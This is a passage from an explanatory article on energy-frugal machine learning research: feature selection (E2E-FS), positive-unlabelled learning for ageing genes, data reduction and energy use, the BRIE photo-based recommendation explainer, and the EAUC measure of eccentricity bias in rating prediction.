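The first term is zero only when every mask is 0 or 1, and the second only when the masks add up to *M*. With four features, a target *M* of 2, and masks of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the first term is 0.62 and the second is 0.40, for a penalty of 1.02. Masks of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give a penalty of zero.

As long as the masks add up to more than *M*, the penalty pushes each one down with a force of 2(1 − γ) + 1. That is 1.2 for the mask at 0.9 and 2.6 for the mask at 0.2, so masks that are already low fall faster and the gap widens. Early in training, the masks depend mostly on the prediction error. The program gradually shifts the weight to the penalty, so that the network learns something about which features matter before it has to drop any. A variant, E2E-FS-Soft, temporarily aims for fewer than *M* features, which removes features faster but sometimes removes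 too many.

The researchers tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is made up of 3,072 numbers. They compared the two versions with DFS, from another team, and SFS, which the three had published with Gama earlier in 2020.

| Method | Accuracy with 153 inputs | Accuracy with 1,536 inputs | Time for 153 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
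| E2E-FS-Soft | 76.5% | 92.7% | 4,180 s |
| E2E-FS | 71.8% | 93.0% | 4,180 s |
| SFS and DFS combined | 68.1% | 91.1% | 7,260 s |
| DFS | 67.4% | 90.7% | 4,840 s |
| SFS, repeated | 64.2% | 91.6% | about 39 hours |
| SFS | 61.0% | 90.4% | 7,260 s |

The advantage is largest when few inputs remain. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DFS was more accurate, and Cancela and colleagues suspect that their method copes less well with inputs that are nearly all black or white. It also needs enough examples. On a lymphoma dataset with 45 patients, plain ranking by mutual information scored 0.944 and E2E-FS at best 0.933, whereas on Gisette, with thousands of examples, E2E-FS led by 0.962 to 0.921. (These scores are balanced accuracies, averaged over selections of 10 to 200 features.)

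It is less clear whether E2E-FS saves energy overall, because the times compare it only with other selection methods. In the image tests, the researchers trained the network on all the inputs for 110 passes, spent another 70 choosing features, and then trained it again, which takes more computation than training once. The mask also turns unwanted pixels into zeros, which an image network processes like any other pixel, so using 153 inputs does not by itself reduce the computation needed for each prediction. The savings come from using the selection to build a smaller model or to stop collecting unneeded data.

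### Learning without confirmed negatives

An ordinary classifier needs both positive and negative examples, but in many fields only the positives are certain. Doctors know who has received a diagnosis, for example, but some people without one are also ill. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning treats the undiagnosed people as unknown, not as healthy. The two-step version first looks for reliable negatives, which are the unlabelled examples least like the known positives. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the positives and the reliable negatives, leaving out the doubtful cases. Alonso Betanzos counts PU learning as a frugal method because the training set becomes smaller and cleaner.

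She, Bertha Guijarro-Berdiñas and two colleagues applied it to ageing. Dietary restriction (eating less without malnutrition) extends the lives of several laboratory species, and biologists want to know which genes are involved. Testing genes in a laboratory is expensive, so a ranking of likely candidates is useful. An earlier method by Magdaleno and others treated every gene without a known link to dietary restriction as a negative example. Paz-Ruza, Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Unlabelled Learning for Identifying New Candidate Dietary Restriction-related Genes...*, objected that this trains the classifier to reject the genes it should discover.

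The larger set had 1,124 genes, 114 with a known link, described by 8,640 terms from the Gene Ontology (GO) catalogue. The other had 986 genes, 110 with a known link, described by their membership of 1,640 biological pathways in the PathDIP database. The program measures the similarity of two genes by dividing the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has. If one gene belongs to four pathways, another to five, and they share three, their similarity is 3 / (4 + 5 − 3) = 0.5.

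An unlabelled gene counts as a reliable negative if its most similar gene is unlabelled and so is a set proportion of its nearest neighbours, for example four out of five. The team then trained two kinds of classifier, both built from many decision trees, and compared their F1 scores with those of the earlier method. F1 combines the share of flagged genes that are known positives with the share of known positives that the classifier flags.

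| Gene features | Classifier | F1, earlier method | F1, PU learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathDIP | CatBoost | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| PathDIP | Balanced random forest | 0.450 | 0.381 |
| GO | CatBoost | 0.463 | 0.491 |
| GO | Balanced random forest | 0.377 | 0.380 |

The best result rose by 0.015, a small but statistically significant gain. Emissions in the same set-up fell by about 40%, because training the classifier on fewer examples saved more emissions than the search for reliable negatives added. PU learning made one of the four combinations clearly worse, perhaps because losing training examples affected that classifier more. All the scores are probably too low, since a flagged gene with a real but undiscovered link to diet counts as a mistake.

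The method assumes that the known genes are a random sample of all the genes involved. Paz-Ruza and colleagues call this reasonable in bioinformatics, but biologists tend to test genes they already suspect. If the undiscovered genes work through quite different pathways, the program will wrongly label them as reliable negatives.

Four genes in the top seven were not in the earlier method's top seven: *IRS1*, *PRKAB1*, *PRKAB2* and *PRKAG1*. (The paper's abstract gives *IRS2* in place of *IRS1*, but *IRS2* was on both lists.) The three *PRKA* genes encode parts of a single enzyme, AMPK, so they probably share many pathways and would score alike, which makes them closer to one discovery than three. Earlier laboratory studies link AMPK to fasting in chicks, mice and killifish. The evidence for *IRS1* is mixed, since mice without the gene still adapted to a restricted diet in every way the experimenters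 measured. The ranking suggests experiments to try, and the team names laboratory validation as the next step.

*Robust gene prioritization for Dietary Restriction via Fast-mRMR Feature Selection techniques* (2025) later addressed the same problem with a faster form of mRMR, a feature-selection method, to filter out uninformative features first. Magdaleno's team had found that combining several kinds of biological data did not necessarily help, but after filtering, combining GO and PathDIP data brought a significant gain. Combining this filter with PU learning was planned as future work.

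### Reusing, sharing and updating models

Transfer learning starts from a model already trained for another task. In one of the keynote's examples, Xception, an image network, learns to tell cats from dogs. The slide compares 20 passes over the data when training from scratch with 6 when using transfer learning. If every pass takes the same amount of computation, transfer learning saves 70%. This figure leaves out the computation used for the original training, but many later users can benefit from that training.

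In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the parameters to a central server, which combines them and sends back the result. Alonso Betanzos's keynote compares the emissions of this approach with those of centralised training on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Federated learning clearly benefits privacy, but it doesn't necessarily save energy, because a model still has to process every example and the parameters have to be transmitted. A model with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each takes up 40 megabytes, so 100 devices that each send and receive it 50 times transfer 400 gigabytes. Her comparison gives every device an equal mix of all the categories, whereas real hospitals see different patients, and training on uneven data usually takes more rounds.

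In class-incremental learning, a model must learn new categories, such as a shop's new products, after its initial training. Training only on the new items tends to erase what the model learned about the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on everything avoids this but repeats the earlier computation. The keynote proposes keeping a compressed store of old examples, mixing them with the new ones, and training the model in a single optimisation step. The stated aims are competitive accuracy, less training time and lower energy use on limited hardware. Compression lets a small device keep more old examples, but if it removes too much detail, they will no longer prevent forgetting.

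### Does less data mean less energy?

Verdecchia and colleagues tested this independently with a spam filter. Their dataset contained 5,574 text messages and 8,169 features, nearly all measures of how often particular words occurred. They trained six kinds of model on 10% to 100% of the messages, then on 10% to 100% of the features. They repeated each set-up 30 times and estimated the energy used with software.

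Using fewer messages saved energy for every model, and the maximum saving ranged from 61.7% for k-nearest neighbours to 92.2% for random forest, which combines many decision trees. Using fewer features cut the energy use of AdaBoost, which also combines many simple models, by up to 75.8%. It saved at most 0.92% for k-nearest neighbours, and in many cases increased that model's energy use. K-nearest neighbours was also the only model whose accuracy clearly depended on having more features.

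This classifier belongs to the same family as the one in the reduced-precision test in Alonso Betanzos's slides. It does little during training except store the examples, and does most of its computation when it makes a prediction. The experiment looked at training, so it could easily miss a saving at the prediction stage, where removing features shortens each comparison between two cases. A hospital that makes thousands of predictions a day should measure that stage as well.

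The loss of accuracy was often small. For random forest and a single decision tree, F1 fell by less than 0.05 if at least a fifth of the messages remained. Preparing the smaller dataset added about 5% to energy use on average when the researchers counted one preparation per training run. That hardly affects a saving of 75.8%, but it would more than cancel the 0.92% that k-nearest neighbours saved with fewer features.

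The choice of model affected energy use even more than the amount of data did. Random forest used 1.98 joules per run, while k-nearest neighbours used 0.01 joules, over 99% less, but random forest was the most accurate. These amounts are tiny, since a 10-watt bulb uses 2 joules in a fifth of a second, but they matter when developers repeat the work. Verdecchia and colleagues cite a language-processing project in which one training run used $5 of electricity and all the research and development used $9,870.

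Large language models are a harder case. Using fewer bits per parameter saves memory: a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a laptop. The effect on energy again depends on the chip, and the effect on quality depends on how well the model tolerates rounding. Halving the training text would roughly halve the computation for one run, but the spam results are a poor guide to what the model would lose. A spam filter chooses between two answers and can learn most of what it needs from about a thousand messages. A language model also has to learn facts that may appear only a few times in trillions of words, so removing text at random will remove some of those facts completely. Removing duplicates is safer because the model is still trained on each passage at least once.

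## Explanations and fairness checks at low cost

Alonso Betanzos believes AI can become both cheaper and easier to understand. Her main example is BRIE, a program that explains a restaurant recommendation with another customer's photo. RedIRIS (2026), Spain's academic computer network, scheduled an invited talk by her for 24 June 2026, and in her slides she described BRIE as more frugal and more accurate than its predecessors.

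BRIE is a second program that runs after the recommender has chosen a restaurant, so it does not make the recommender itself smaller or easier to interpret. Her example therefore supports the narrower claim that a better explainer can also use fewer computing resources.

### A photo the user might have taken

The idea came from a group at the University of Oviedo. Díez, Pérez-Núñez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Personalized Recommendations by Learning from Users' Photos*, which first appeared in 2020, assumed that people photograph a restaurant to justify their opinion of it. Someone who always photographs the terrace presumably cares about terraces, so a picture of the terrace should be a good reason for her to try somewhere new. Since she has not been there yet, the program looks for the existing photo that she would most probably have taken:

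p* = argmax Pr(u, p), over all photos p of the restaurant

Pr(u, p) is the estimated probability that user u would take photo p, and argmax gives the photo with the highest probability. If a restaurant has three photos with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the user sees the second.

In one of the group's examples, a user had uploaded eight photos, only one of which showed food. For this user, the program ranked 40 photos of a restaurant that was new to it and put the food photos last. The photo she had taken there came seventh, behind six others of the building or dining room.

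The assumption does not distinguish praise from complaint, because the training data include photos from both good and bad reviews. When Díez and colleagues ranked 30 photos of a restaurant in Gijón by the tastes of customers who had disliked it, the top photo showed it from across the street, with parked cars hiding the front. A user who mostly photographs what annoys her could get a discouraging picture as the reason for a recommendation.

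### From ELVis to BRIE

The Oviedo group called its model ELVis (Explaining Likings Visually). It represents each user by 256 adjustable numbers. An image network that other researchers had already trained turns each photo into 1,536 numbers, which ELVis reduces to 256. It then joins the two lists and passes them through several neural network layers to produce a probability.

ELVis learns by classifying pairs of users and photos according to whether the user took the photo. For every real photo, the training set contains 20 identical copies, plus 10 photos that other people took in the same restaurant and 10 from other restaurants. About 15,000 training photos in Gijón therefore become about 600,000 examples, which stay the same throughout training.

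Alonso Betanzos and three colleagues first simplified the network in *Sustainable personalisation and explainability in Dyadic Data Systems* (Paz-Ruza, Eiras-Franco et al., 2022). They replaced its layers with an inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This model, MF-ELVis, cut training emissions by up to 80%. But it needed 1,024 numbers per user to perform as well as ELVis, or 138 million numbers for the 134,816 users in the London data.

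BRIE (Bayesian Ranking of Images for Explainability) keeps the inner product and changes what the model learns. Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Transparency on Recommender Systems*, argued that sorting photos into two classes is a poor substitute for ranking them, which is the real task. BRIE therefore looks at two photos at once, one that the user took and one that she did not, and training pushes the first score above the second. The penalty for each pair is:

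penalty = −log σ(score of own photo − score of other photo)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a user has two numbers, 2 for interiors and −1 for food. An interior photo with the values 1.5 and 0.2 scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 2.8, and a food photo with the values 0.1 and 2 scores −1.8. If she took the interior photo, the difference is 4.6 and the penalty is only 0.01. If she took the food photo, the difference is −4.6 and the penalty is 4.61, so training will change her numbers considerably.

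At the start of each training round, BRIE draws one new random photo by somebody else for every real one, so it stores no copies and the training set stays at its original size. Some of these random photos will be ones the user would have liked. With a fixed training set, the model would repeat that mistake in every round, but BRIE will usually have replaced the photo by the next round. The team also blanks out a random three-quarters of the numbers at each training step to stop the model from memorising its examples.

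BRIE beat both predecessors in all six cities tested: Gijón, Barcelona, Madrid, New York, Paris and London. It emitted about 75% less CO2 than ELVis in training and about half as much in use. The main version has 64 numbers per user, a quarter of what ELVis has and a sixteenth of what MF-ELVis has. (The abstract's claim of a model up to 64 times smaller seems to refer to a version with only four numbers.)

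BRIE's lead in accuracy is moderate. It scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on AUC, the chance that the user's own photo ranks above a randomly chosen rival, where guessing scores 0.5. BRIE is about 6% better than the runner-up on the published scores, although the text gives 7.5%.

Even an efficient explainer adds to a system's total energy use. Paz-Ruza and colleagues say that ELVis takes about as many resources to run as the recommender it explains. If each used 100 units of energy and BRIE halved the explainer's use, the total would fall from 200 to 150, which is still more than the 100 a site would use without explanations.

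### Better training data, at very different costs

All three models share a weakness in their data. Most users upload few photos, and nobody labels a photo as a bad explanation. In *Sustainable techniques to improve Data Quality for training image-based explanatory models* (2024), Paz-Ruza, Esteban-Martínez and colleagues, again including Alonso Betanzos, tried three remedies.

The first is PU learning, which they applied to each user separately. The program averages the numbers that describe a user's photos to get her typical photo, then measures how similar each of her photos is to it. Another person's photo counts as a reliable negative if it is no more similar to the typical photo than the least similar tenth of her own photos are. If a user has only one photo, that photo is the typical photo and its similarity is perfect, so every other person's photo counts as a reliable negative and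 the filter excludes nothing.

The other two remedies create extra photos for users who have uploaded few. One alters their existing photos by blurring them, cutting pieces out or changing their geometry. The other uses an image generator to produce pictures from the text of their reviews.

The team scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which is higher when a model places the user's own photo nearer the top. If there is one right answer and it is at position *r* in the top ten, the score is 1 / log₂(*r* + 1). First place scores 1, third place 0.5, seventh place 0.33 and anything below tenth place 0. The published figure is the average over the test cases with more than ten photos to rank.

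| Model and training data | Training emissions (g CO2e) | Training time | NDCG@10, Gijón |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVis | 7.96 | 62 min | 0.262 |
| MF-ELVis | 2.67 | 13 min | 0.278 |
| BRIE | 1.49 | 13 min | 0.306 |
| ELVis + PU learning | 4.86 | 23 min | 0.280 |
| ELVis + altered photos | 7.84 | 36 min | 0.290 |
| ELVis + generated images | 57.58 | 5 h 20 min | 0.292 |
| BRIE + PU learning | 1.73 | 16 min | 0.299 |
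| BRIE + altered photos | 4.92 | 29 min | 0.301 |
| BRIE + generated images | 47.71 | 4 h 4 min | 0.306 |

The paper does not name the city the emissions refer to, so they may not match the Gijón scores exactly. Still, training BRIE emitted 81% less than training ELVis, and BRIE ranked photos better, which is the strongest evidence for her claim. The amounts are tiny, since an ordinary car emits 8 grams in well under 100 metres. The rankings could also be better. In Gijón, BRIE put the user's own photo in the top ten in only 54% of cases with more than ten photos.

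PU learning cut ELVis's emissions by 39% and improved its rankings in all three cities tested. Generated images raised its emissions sevenfold and performed barely better in Gijón than altered photos, which added no emissions. BRIE gained little from any of the three methods. Its largest improvement in NDCG@10 was 0.002, in Barcelona, and all three lowered its score slightly in Madrid. The team suspects that the blanking-out during training dilutes their effect. PU learning even raised BRIE's emissions, probably because BRIE uses only one negative per photo, which leaves few to remove.

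Paz-Ruza and colleagues reply that the extra emissions from training become negligible in the long run, because a busy site uses the model so often that inference produces most of the emissions. TripAdvisor, which supplied the photos, receives 100 million reviews a year. Suppose that explaining 1,000 recommendations emits 0.1 grams, a figure invented for illustration. A site that explains a million recommendations a day would then take half a day to emit the 50 grams that generated images add to ELVis's training emissions. A small booking site that explains 1,000 a week would take almost ten years.

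The reply also holds only if the site rarely retrains. BRIE needs partial retraining before it can explain anything to a new customer, so a growing site has to retrain it repeatedly. Where inference produces most of the emissions, the choice of model matters more than the training data, because only a different model lowers the emissions from each use.

### Persuasion and understanding

A photo can persuade someone to visit a restaurant without explaining why the system recommended it. If the site switched to a recommender that favours restaurants that pay for promotion, BRIE would still show the same user the same photo of the same restaurant, because it receives only the user and the restaurant, with no information about how the recommender matched them. Its designers see this independence as an advantage because BRIE can work with any recommender.

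Zanon, Rocha and Manzato (2023), in *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?*, note that researchers also call explanations of this kind justifications, because they do not reveal the system's exact logic. A justification gives a reason the user might like the restaurant, while a faithful explanation gives the reason the system picked it. A faithful explanation might be that people who liked the same eight restaurants as the user also liked this one. An engineer can test that explanation by deleting those people's ratings and checking whether the recommendation disappears, but could not run such a test on a photo of a terrace.

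BRIE's own choices are opaque too. The two numbers in the example above stood for interiors and food, but the 64 numbers in the real model have no such labels, so nobody can tell from them why it ranked one photo above another.

Photos show the actual restaurant, which generated text or images may not, so a user who cares about terraces can see whether she likes this one. Helping her decide is a good aim for a restaurant site, but it falls short of what Alonso Betanzos means by explainability in her 2025 article, which is giving people clear reasons for a result such as a refused loan. Explanations are most needed in cases like that, where a photo would be no use.

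The researchers also did not ask any users what they thought of the photos. Díez and colleagues considered a survey but found it hard to arrange because they would have had to reach people through TripAdvisor. They assumed that a model which recognises a user's own photos will also satisfy her, and conceded that a field test would probably be fairer. The BRIE and data-quality experiments used the same kind of offline test, which compares rankings with stored data. This test can count a good explanation as wrong, such as a picture of the terrace that is almost identical to the user's own but was taken by another customer.

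Offline scores are generally a poor guide to what users understand. Zanon and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on explaining recommendations and found that only 14 included experiments with users. Nobody had validated the usual offline measures against users' perceptions. In their own user study, explanations that cited common features, such as "drama" for a film, were associated with greater transparency and trust, while those that cited rarer features were associated with engagement and persuasion. The most persuasive explanations may therefore not be the easiest to understand.

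Another problem with NDCG, according to Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) in *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, is that it needs a correct answer to compare with. Researchers often take that answer from online reviews, which can be biased and leave out some kinds of people. BRIE's tests, for example, leave out everyone who never uploads a photo.

User studies also have weaknesses. In the 158 that Wardatzky and colleagues examined, the participants often did not represent the people who use such systems. Asking whether an explanation seems clear is not enough either. *Towards Explanations for Visual Recommender Systems of Artistic Images* (Dominguez, Messina and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with art recommendations in which explanations made one method seem more explainable without making people trust it more. With a more accurate method, explanations increased both perceived explainability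 and trust. A better test of BRIE would show some users its photo and others a random photo of the same restaurant, then ask both groups to predict what the system will recommend next. If BRIE's photos only persuade, the users who see them will visit more restaurants but predict no better than the others.

### Finding models that play safe

A faithful explanation of a predicted rating might be as disappointing as "You usually give high ratings, and so do this restaurant's other customers." A model can look accurate by predicting ratings close to the user's and restaurant's averages while learning little about anyone's tastes. In *Beyond RMSE and MAE* (2024), Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues call this eccentricity bias and propose a measure, EAUC, to detect it.

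The usual measures summarise the errors over a whole dataset. MAE (mean absolute error) is the average size of the error. RMSE (root mean squared error) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. Ordinary cases dominate both measures if there are enough of them.

EAUC starts from the value one would expect for a user and an item, the midpoint between the user's average rating and the item's average rating. The eccentricity of a rating is its distance from that midpoint:

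eccentricity = | rating − (user's average + item's average) / 2 |

For example, suppose a user gives 4.6 stars on average and a restaurant averages 4.4, so the expected value is 4.5. If she has a terrible meal there and gives it 1 star, the eccentricity is 3.5. A model that predicts 4.2 is wrong by 3.2 stars, whereas random guesses between 1 and 5 would be wrong by 2 on average.

If we add 99 ordinary ratings, with eccentricities spread from 0 to 1, and the model misses each by 0.5, the MAE over all 100 is 0.53 and the RMSE is 0.59, which looks respectable. To calculate EAUC, the program sorts the ratings by eccentricity, plots the error against it and measures the area under the curve. The ordinary ratings contribute an area of 0.5, and the stretch from 1 to 3.5 contributes 2.5 × (0.5 + 3.2) / 2 = 4.6. Dividing the total by the square of the rating range, 4² = 16, gives an EAUC of 0.32.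 A perfect model scores 0, and one that always predicts the midpoint scores 0.5 if the eccentricities cover the full range.

The team tested several models on data about films, cancer drugs, trade and small loans. The table gives the results for matrix factorisation, the technique behind MF-ELVis, with results for random guessing in brackets. Lower values are better throughout.

| Data | RMSE | MAE | EAUC |
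|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.840 (1.710) | 0.657 (1.397) | 0.315 (0.361) |
| Netflix (film ratings) | 0.826 (1.696) | 0.635 (1.386) | 0.354 (0.395) |
| CTRPv2 (effect of drugs on cancer cells) | 1.279 (5.804) | 0.902 (5.689) | 0.105 (0.207) |
| Kiva (small loans) | 0.405 (1.111) | 0.205 (0.952) | 0.440 (0.408) |

On the Netflix data, the model had half the error of random guessing by the usual measures but was only slightly better by EAUC, and it did worse than random guessing on the most eccentric ratings. Checking each star rating separately did not expose the problem. The model beat random guessing even on one-star ratings as a group, because many of them come from harsh critics or concern bad films and are easy to predict. On the Kiva data, all four models tested had a worse EAUC than random guessing. A simple comparison would also have raised suspicion about Kiva,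 because always predicting the midpoint gave an RMSE of 0.413, almost as good as the model's 0.405.

EAUC takes little computation, as it needs only averages, a sort and some addition, but it is less stable than the usual measures. In the worked example, a single rating produced 90% of the area. On MovieLens, the EAUC of one model, Glocal-K, varied by about 10% between runs, while its RMSE varied by less than 1%. This instability weakens one of the paper's examples. Paz-Ruza and colleagues report that a model called Bayesian SVD++ was much less biased on the drug data than its rivals despite a higher RMSE. But its EAUC was 0.074, against 0.078 for the model with the lowest RMSE, and that gap is well within the variation between runs.

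Correcting a finished model takes less computation than training a new one, and the team tried four simple corrections on the Netflix model. The mildest lowered EAUC from 0.354 to 0.307 but raised RMSE from 0.826 to 0.879. The strongest lowered EAUC to 0.253 but raised RMSE to 1.186, which is worse than always predicting the midpoint. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a large error does. A film site may prefer the lower average error, while a hospital choosing drug doses has more reason to avoid large errors for unusual patients.

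Eccentricity bias is only one kind of unfairness. EAUC compares predictions with recorded values, so it cannot show whether those values are unfair. The American hospital algorithm that used past spending as a substitute for medical need could have predicted spending perfectly, with an ideal EAUC of 0, and still favoured white patients.
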